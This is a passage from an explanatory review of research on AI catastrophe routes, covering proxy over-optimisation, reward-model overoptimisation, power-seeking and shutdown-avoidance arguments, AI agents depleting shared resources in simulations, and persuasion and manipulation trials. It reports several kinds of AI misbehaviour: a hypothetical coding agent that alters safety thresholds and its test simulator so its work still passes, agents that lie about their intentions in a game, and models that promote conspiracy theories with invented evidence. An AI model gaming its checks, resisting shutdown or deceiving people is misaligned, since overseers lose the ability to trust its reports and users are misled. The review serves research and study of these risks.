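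Neth also finds the theorem's condition too weak, because a high enough minimum can prevent the harm. In the worked example, if the reserve could not fall below 25, the system would stop at (75, 25), with a value of 7.54, and people would still be better off than at the start. Neth finds the condition too strong as well, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can do damage under those measures too.

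Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, with two requirements. Some attribute missing from the proxy must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. If both hold, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off. The worked example meets this condition if the reserve can fall below 20. This version seems more useful because people can ask whether any gain elsewhere would make up for running a particular aquifer or power grid down to its minimum. Like the original theorem, though, it describes only the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the harm would come.

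### Over-optimisation in language models

The same rise and fall appears in language models that are now several generations old. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimises a language model too strongly for a reward model's score. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised GPT-3-era language models for the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's score.

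The large model's score first rose and then fell. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The true score R then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

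Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep. Gao and colleagues also calculated that regularly retraining the reward model on fresh ratings should raise the final score. They didn't test this prediction, but it supports updating the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger language models exploit a proxy more. A model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with the common view that the danger grows with capability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that stronger optimisation for a proxy makes it more likely to diverge from what people intended. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the two, without any deliberate deception. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes,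 and neither model was capable of manipulating its reward model, so their result is weak evidence about today's systems. The experiment does show that over-optimisation doesn't require great intelligence, although the only harm was worse answers and no resource was depleted.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

Two papers from 2026 deal more directly with catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information designers would have to put into a goal to make it safe. It assumes that the goal scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designers fix this goal in advance, and the system then learns how its environment works and picks the strategy with the highest expected score.

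This definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot acting at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the whole world. A result counts as catastrophic if its value is below a chosen threshold between these two. The definition is technical and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost.

They prove that the goal must contain at least

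(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome has the best chance. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. Describing one good future is not enough because it may turn out to be unreachable, so the designers need roughly 1/p alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a goal might need millions or billions of them, which would be impossible to supply.

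This estimate is questionable, because describing an outcome in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If, for illustration, the threshold is 0.5 and both p and the baseline for random goals are one in a million, then D is about 9 bits. The total is then 9 million bits, or roughly one megabyte, which is smaller than many phone photos. A minimum this low no longer shows that writing a safe goal is impossible, though it could still be hard.

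The size of p depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is an exact record of everything that happens, p is tiny and the requirement is enormous. But people mostly care about broad kinds of outcome, such as whether the taps work. A capable system could nearly always reach some acceptable outcome, so p would be close to 1. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small even if similar outcomes were grouped together, but only by assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. They also assume that knowing how people feel about one group tells us nothing about how they feel about the others, which is not how human preferences usually work.

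The example of a coding agent at an electricity company is more persuasive than the calculation. The company rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The agent would need much less ability than the theorem assumes, and coding agents have already tampered with tests to improve their scores.

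The paper also has a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Even if designers can convey only a little about what they want, some level of optimisation does better than acting at random, as long as people hold the system to that level. The theory does not cover two important cases. One is a goal that people keep updating. The other is a system that stops learning before deployment, as many AI systems do, and so may not be maximising anything while people use it.

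### Small errors in what a system values

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose that designers can compare a system's values with their own and reject any system whose values differ too much. They then look for catastrophic values that would still pass this test.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1. It would pass a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an agent with one bad rating would pass unless the test allowed less than about one error in a million. In general, if people consider no state perfect, only a test that allows no errors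 can rule out catastrophe.

The agent's power determines how much this matters. In one of the paper's models of optimisation, each state's probability is proportional to e<sup>k × rating</sup>, where k is the agent's power. The trains crash 25% of the time when k is zero and the agent sets the switches at random, and about 70% of the time when k is 10. The theorems describe what happens as k goes to infinity.

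When the possible states form a continuous range, a catastrophic set of values can pass any such test, however strict. The proof takes values close to people's and adds a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues admit that such values are unnatural, and they show only that these values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their tests also limit how often the system disagrees with people, but not how badly. If its ratings were within 0.05 of people's in every state, the state it rated highest could be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, by people's ratings. The danger comes from large errors in rare states that nobody has checked. *Alignment via Generalization* suggests looking for such errors by judging a system on measures of success not used in its training.

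The paper also shows that a system that values everything people value, but weighs the parts differently, can cause catastrophe if some efficient state is terrible for people. A state is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In the worked example, a system that maximises 99 ln a + ln b values both output and the reserve but ends at (99, 1), which is such a state. A smaller error in the weights does much less harm. A system that gives output one and a half times the weight of the reserve ends at (60, 40), with a value of 7.78, just below the best possible 7.82.

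### Resource acquisition as an instrumental goal

In the models so far, a system drains a resource because turning it into something else directly raises its reward. A different argument holds that almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises the argument that time, space, matter and free energy can serve almost any goal, for example as extra hardware, backups or protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea instrumental convergence.

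A simple case shows why an agent might avoid being shut down. Suppose ten outcomes are possible, and an agent can either shut down, which leads to one of them, or stay on and choose among the other nine. If we know nothing about its goal, there is a 90% chance that its favourite outcome is one of the nine. Alexander Turner and others have proved theorems along these lines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that these theorems rely on quite specific assumptions about the agent's goals or its surroundings.

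Tarsney's own version needs fewer assumptions. It represents an agent's choices as a tree of decisions and chance events, and its unknown goal as a random ranking of the final outcomes. In this model, power is useful for most goals, but that often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. For instance, if an agent has to choose between a store of fuel and a store of water, which one gives it more power depends on its goal. Tarsney finds the theory more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which makes it less useful for AI short of superintelligence.

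Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that existential risk requires much more than these results establish. Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent can pursue some power without going to catastrophic lengths. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Misalignment also comes in degrees, and a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would not be dangerous. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, the model refused to give everyone tumours for research.

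That last piece of evidence is weak, because a model can reject a plan in conversation and still take harmful shortcuts during a task. The point about multiple goals is stronger. The worked example supports it, since a system that gives reasonable weight to the reserve leaves plenty of it. But Thorstad is disputing the risk of permanent human disempowerment. A billion-dollar catastrophe could still come from an agent that seeks only a little more than it should, if people have put it in charge of something critical.

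The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has made a related objection, that randomly chosen goals only bias an agent towards certain choices and do not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent, responds that its argument does not depend on choosing goals at random. It still concedes that an incentive is not enough to predict what an agent will do if the strength of that incentive is unknown.

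### Which results need superhuman power

The results differ greatly in the ability they require.

| Result | What the system must be able to do | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem | Keep raising its proxy until no resources are left to move | No, if it already controls the resource |
| Gao and colleagues' experiment | Produce many answers, or train against a reward model | No |
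| Cross and colleagues' railway | Choose among four switch settings | No |
| Cross and colleagues' continuous world | Find and reach one tiny region among all possible states | Probably |
| Marklund and colleagues' theorem | Understand its environment and find the best possible strategy | Yes |
| Seizing power over humanity | Overcome organised human resistance | Yes |

In the cases that need no superhuman ability, people have already handed over control, as the utilities did in the aquifer example.

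### Limits and corrections in real systems

Real goals are often bounded, unlike the ones in these models. If the reward in the worked example stopped rising once output reached 60, the system could stop at (60, 40) and leave people better off than at the start. But a system that must meet its target with high probability may still build a large safety margin by drawing down the reserve.

Diminishing returns in the reward do not by themselves make a system stop. A system rewarded for ln a gains less from each additional unit, but it still gains something, so it continues. A penalty for using the resource can make it stop. If each unit of output reduced the reward by 0.02, the system would stop at exactly 50. To set that penalty, though, people would have to know how much the reserve is worth to them.

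Other people and organisations, such as a rival user, a regulator or an angry customer, may also stop a system long before it reaches its maximum. Neth accepts that the system's lack of control could prevent the harm but considers it unwise to rely on this. Competition can also increase the harm, since users of a shared fishery or aquifer may each take more for fear that the others will.

Physical limits rule out the theorem's unlimited losses. A reserve can't fall below zero, and equipment may fail or pumps may reach their capacity before then. Whether the loss is catastrophic depends on what the reserve is. Running out of drinking water, for example, can kill people within days.

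Human correction is probably the most important difference, because people rarely leave a goal unchanged while things visibly get worse. How much it helps depends on timing. Suppose readings of the reserve arrive 20 weeks late. If the system moves one unit a week, people learn that it has reached (50, 50) when it is really at (70, 30), where the value is 7.65, and little harm is done. At five units a week, the reserve is gone ten weeks before people learn that the system has reached (50, 50). The off signal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would then only freeze the world with the reserve empty, and a real aquifer may take decades to refill.

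## Experiments on AI agents sharing a limited resource

A system with an incomplete goal can drain a resource on its own, as the previous section showed. Several systems that share a resource can also drain it, even if each has a reasonable goal. Suppose each town in the aquifer example had its own AI agent, instructed to keep that town supplied. An agent that pumped less would leave more water for everyone, but only its own town would have to use less. Since 2024, researchers have used simulations to study how AI agents handle this problem.

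### The common-pool resource problem

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon used a model of a fishery to show that when anyone may fish, competition destroys the surplus the fishery could have produced. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that the tragedy is avoidable by finding communities that had kept fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems going for generations. These communities monitored who took what, punished rule-breakers lightly at first and then more heavily, and made rules at several levels.

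*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a game in which four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and every token is worth less the more the group takes. The group earns the most, about 53 points, if it takes 46 tokens in total. But if each player maximises their own earnings, they take about 18 tokens each, or 74 in total, and the group earns only 34 points.

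Many shared resources also grow back. A common model of this is logistic renewal:

renewal per round = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the current stock, K is the most the reserve can hold and r is the growth rate. The reserve renews slowly when it is nearly empty, because little is left to grow, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room for growth. Renewal peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full.

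With K = 100 and r = 0.4, peak renewal is 10 units a round. If users of a half-full reserve take 8 units a round, the stock rises and settles near 72, where renewal is also 8. If they take 12, renewal can't keep up at any stock level, and the reserve runs out in the 14th round. It loses only about 10 units in the first five rounds but the last 24 in the final four. Once the stock is down to 24, renewal is about 7 a round, so even cutting use to 8 would still empty the reserve.

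Selfish users don't necessarily let this happen, since they will need the reserve later too. Game theorists have found that the outcome depends partly on how much users value the future.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of a small community that was the first widely used test of language models on this problem. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

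A group survived if its resource lasted 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, managed this in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never managed it. Several emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent caught 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught over the year. Even a selfish agent would want the larger catch, so this looks more like poor planning than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept their fisheries going for longer.

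Among the four models that survived most often, removing the agents' discussions increased overuse by about 22%. Adding one sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, but the sentence also stated the sustainable amount as a number, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

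The good results were also easy to disrupt. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All of these models are long out of date, so the survival rates are mostly of historical interest.

### Draining the energy commons

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and also calculated whether the agents could have avoided depletion. Four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user who has spare power by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Each user's spare power falls 2.75 kWh short of that need, so the group is short by 11 kWh. An agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of its user's demand or draw on a shared reserve, which can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. If the reserve can't cover the draws, the agents have to import expensive power from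 the grid.

The prompt gave each agent the goal of keeping its own power on for as long as the run lasted, while limiting both imports and switching off. It included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to protect the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents were not told this.

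The reserve followed the logistic rule. In the main experiment, the researchers varied only its growth rate, so that the group's demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times peak renewal. They measured the "reserve gap", the reserve's average shortfall below half full over the run, as a fraction of the half-full level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The table gives the average over ten runs for each model, and the last two rows give the researchers' calculations for self-interested users.

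| Group | Demand 0.8 × peak renewal | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested users, more patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users, less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than peak renewal, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When demand was higher, every model drew the reserve down. At the highest ratio of demand to peak renewal, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents protected their own supply early on but damaged it later, with more than 93% of the expensive imports coming in the second half of the run.

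The agents could have avoided this with a fairly small cut in use. At the highest ratio, peak renewal was 9.2 kWh, so the group needed to save about 1.8 kWh a night, or roughly 0.5 kWh per agent out of the 3 kWh each could switch off.

The researchers' calculations confirm that depletion was avoidable. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the other, each user looks after only itself. Both use a discount factor, which sets how much later service counts. At 0.95 per round, service ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as service now, and the users preserve the reserve in both calculations at every demand level. At 0.90, service ten rounds away counts about 35% as much. The planner preserves the reserve, but the self-interested users drain it about as badly as Grok did.

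So selfishness alone did not make depletion inevitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers but don't claim that the models are impatient. Weak planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. The calculations used the exact rules of the simulation, but the agents saw only the current state of the reserve and its expected renewal. They had no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't see that the reserve was falling. Agents with memory of earlier rounds might have done better.

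Setting the models to reason more cut Gemini's gap at the highest ratio from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not improve results for GPT or Grok. A faster-growing reserve didn't help when demand rose in proportion, and the gaps reached 0.63 to 0.72.

The harm inside the game was small. At the highest ratio, the groups imported an average of 17 to 40 kWh from the grid over the run, out of a total demand of 960 kWh, although this leaves out the demand they switched off. The harm could be greater with a real reserve, which might have no grid to back it up.

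### Single models in charge of a resource

Giving one agent control of the whole reserve would remove the coordination problem, but the agent would still have to be competent to preserve the reserve. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks where more is not always better. In one task, a model harvests a pool of up to 20 units that regrows faster when more is left. A model that keeps the pool well stocked can take nearly 6 units per step, but if it takes everything each time, only 1 unit grows back.

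*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that neither model did well. One let the pool fill up and then took too little. The other took too much, which slowed the regrowth, but it never exhausted the pool.

The models did worse when they had to keep two quantities within a target range. They often managed this for a while, then began pushing one quantity ever higher, even though this lowered their reported rewards. An incomplete goal can't explain this, because the models received a separate score for every objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its recent actions instead of responding to their effects. The evidence is limited to ten runs of 100 steps per model, and the researchers identified many of the patterns by reading logs.

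Pressure from an operator can also change how a model treats a resource. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave a 30-billion-parameter model decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They increased the pressure in six stages, from a neutral request to measures such as a threat to decommission the model. Averaged over the stages, the model chose the irreversible option about 25% of the time. This rose to 97% when the system prompt told it to talk warmly about sustainability but let near-term business results decide. Extra training on documents about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI cut the 25% figure to below 9%. The most heavily trained of the three versions performed worst, so more of this training is not always better.

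### Hundreds of agents

Groups of four or five agents are much smaller than those that might share a computing service. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made larger groups practical by asking each model to write a strategy once and turn it into a program. People can also inspect these programs before using them. The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for both selfish strategies and ones that put the group first.

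In the resource game, each player takes either an equal share of the stock or half that amount. If everyone takes a full share from a full stock in the same round, the resource is permanently gone. Claude and GPT groups of only cooperative strategies did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's cooperative strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible result to the best.

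Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The population ended up at 91% of the scale when agents played in groups of four, but at only 15% in groups of 64, where 81% of users had chosen selfish agents.

The difference probably comes from how often cooperators are grouped only with each other. If half of all users choose cooperative agents, a random group of four is entirely cooperative one time in 16. Such groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion, so cooperators almost always share a group with selfish agents, which earn more.

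This result depends on anonymous agents that can't communicate and on users who copy whatever succeeds. It doesn't predict whether or how quickly real users would become more selfish. But it suggests that a safety test with four agents could give false reassurance about a service that thousands will share.

### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom's communities succeeded partly by making rules, so researchers have let agents make rules too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim so that five agents could propose laws as computer code, test them and vote on them. Laws could limit catches, fine members, share out savings or expel someone. Each agent needed seven fish a round to stay in the community.

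When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. This is weak evidence that laws helped, because there were only 40 runs of each kind and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21).

In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity fell until it could sustainably supply 28 fish a round, enough for exactly four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of groups with laws succeeded in this setting, and no groups without laws did. The agents often proposed expelling a named member but passed only 1.6% of such laws across all settings. Letting one agent enact laws without a majority raised the success rate in the harshest setting to only 15%, so voting was not the only problem. Extra reasoning raised the rate to 27.5%, as did starting with 100 units in a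 shared treasury. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members.

How a proposal was designed and worded strongly affected agents' votes. Rehm varied when one expulsion law would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. In another test, changing one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Relying on agents' votes as a safeguard would therefore be risky, because whoever writes the ballot could largely decide the result.

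### False declarations

Communication helps only if agents can rely on what others tell them. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of GPT-5-mini in a game where they built industry, attacked neighbours and drew on a shared biosphere. Everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers misled the agents into thinking that green energy could restore the biosphere.

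Agents could announce whom they would attack next. The study counted an announcement as a lie if it didn't match the agent's next action, so an agent that threatened a neighbour and then changed its mind would count as lying. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies even when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were when they had permission. Promises of peace followed by an attack, the clearest betrayal, made up only 0.4 to 2% of announcements.

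Unreliable announcements still seemed to help the group as a whole. Extinctions fell from 40% of runs without announcements to 7% with them, although a smaller share of individual agents survived. When the biosphere was large, agents preserved less of it if they could see how much remained (57%, compared with 73% when they couldn't). Bhandary and colleagues produced the study at a five-day workshop using a single model, and ran each of these last two conditions only five times.

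### Comparison with people

People overuse shared resources too. In laboratory games, Ostrom and her colleagues found that groups who couldn't talk took far too much, and that conversation helped even when nothing enforced people's promises. Communication had a similar effect in GovSim. The energy agents couldn't talk, so they are closer to the laboratory groups without communication than to the communities Ostrom studied in the field. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test human groups in their game, so it is unclear whether people would have preserved the reserve.

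*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares six language models with 19 human groups more directly, using a game in which one of four players, the king, has more power over a shared pool than the others. When playing the king, four of the models took more than the human range in the first round, and the other two took an amount within it. Several models were much closer to people in the weaker roles. With only five runs per model, this is slight evidence that AI agents may handle power over a resource worse than they handle an equal share.

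However, models are not generally greedier than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds that models were mostly fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the choices that game theory predicts for self-interested players. Those self-interested choices would lead to overuse in a one-off game like the one with 46 tokens.

### What carries over to grids, markets and computing pools

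Most of these experiments used small, cheap models, much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026. Better models did better in GovSim, and a stronger model might easily work out that each energy user had to give up half a kilowatt-hour. But calculating the sustainable total isn't enough to predict whether the others will stay within it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

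Instructions that invite selfishness are fairly realistic, because a company that pays for an agent will usually want it to serve that company. The lack of anyone managing the resource is less realistic. Power grids have operators who can disconnect users, prices often rise when supplies are short, and computing services limit how much each customer can use. These controls serve much the same purpose as the rules that Ostrom's communities made for themselves, and the energy experiment left nearly all of them out. Its findings therefore apply best where such controls are missing or too slow, or where AI agents run them too.

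Some shared resources on the internet already have few controls. Willis and colleagues cite automated programs that collected training data for language models so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. The damage was minor, but it happened without anyone intending an attack.

The agents are sensitive to prompts, so specific numbers from these experiments are hard to apply elsewhere. A depletion rate could change completely under different instructions. Some failures may also be easy to fix, as the single added sentence in GovSim suggests. But a fix in the prompt works only if every operator uses it, and an operator gains by leaving it out while the others restrain themselves. A withdrawal limit built into the reserve would not depend on the operators' prompts.

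The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of failure. In the energy game, each request served a real need, and the problem was visible only in the level of the reserve. An operator could check for it before deployment by running many copies of an agent together on a simulation of the actual reserve, including droughts or cold spells in which demand exceeds renewal. None of the experiments involved a critical resource or caused anything like a catastrophe, and none estimates how likely one is.

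## Experiments on AI persuasion and on AI advice in crises

An AI system short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by depleting a shared resource or by steering people towards destructive acts. The second route takes several steps. The system has to change what someone believes or wants, and that person has to form an intention and act on it. Either many people must act, or one of them must be in a position to do enormous damage. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to make people violent, so researchers have tested the steps separately and used harmless acts in place of destructive ones.

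### Changing political opinions

The largest trials are about ordinary political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on conversations between 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Each participant talked with one model, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1). In participants who talked with an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

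The team also tested what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The team also had models generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Someone with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without any company's safeguards.

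Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to fabricate evidence didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

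Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. The main reason seems to be the amount of text the AI produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with how many of the partner's claims were false.

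When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to change someone's mind permanently. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour being lobbied by a chatbot. But the trials did not test a chatbot that someone already talks to every day for advice or company, which would have their attention and could repeat its message.

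### Promoting conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are more closely linked to violence than most policy questions are, because they often identify an enemy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

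| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, but a single instruction to be truthful removed about two-thirds of the harmful effect. The newer models were allowed to invent evidence, and Claude, Gemini and Grok nearly always promoted the theory when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite the same instruction, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore prevent much of this behaviour, although three of the four newer models lacked that protection when the team tested them.

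Truthfulness is only a partial safeguard, because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Even the truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief somewhat. Of the three newer models that complied, Claude raised belief the most, although 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for the other two.

Two other results are more reassuring. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level, although the correction came immediately and a real user might never receive one. The newer models also did little to make people more willing to promote the theories in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a supportive post fell by 23.9 points after a model argued against the theory,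 but rose by at most 8.8 points after a model argued for it, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they have only just started to believe, and violence requires far more commitment than a post.

### From opinion to action

Some trials have measured real actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

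The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Packing a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The most effective strategy mixed techniques such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when and how to act. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If violence worked the same way, an AI system could do harm without converting anyone, by encouraging people who already held violent views. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, whereas violence is dangerous and illegal, and most people have strong inhibitions against it.

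Models can also persuade people to donate small amounts of money. In the trial with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

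Google DeepMind has tested AI manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through guilt or false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence some participants on public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when the prompt asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

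The model influenced behaviour more than the cards did on two of six measures. More people agreed to sign a petition, and more staked a bonus on their chosen investment. More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. Counting a model's manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate its influence. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they could not ethically cause serious harm.

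Even a very large trial could miss a rare but serious effect. Suppose a year of using a chatbot led one extra person in 100,000 to commit a serious act of violence. Among 100 million users, that would be 1,000 extra acts. In a trial as large as the one in *Science*, we would expect fewer than one, even if every participant used the chatbot for a full year. The persuasion trials therefore provide no evidence that chatbots cause violence, but they also can't rule out an effect of this size. To look for such an effect, researchers need case reports and usage data, which make it much harder to establish cause.

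### Simulated users with delusions

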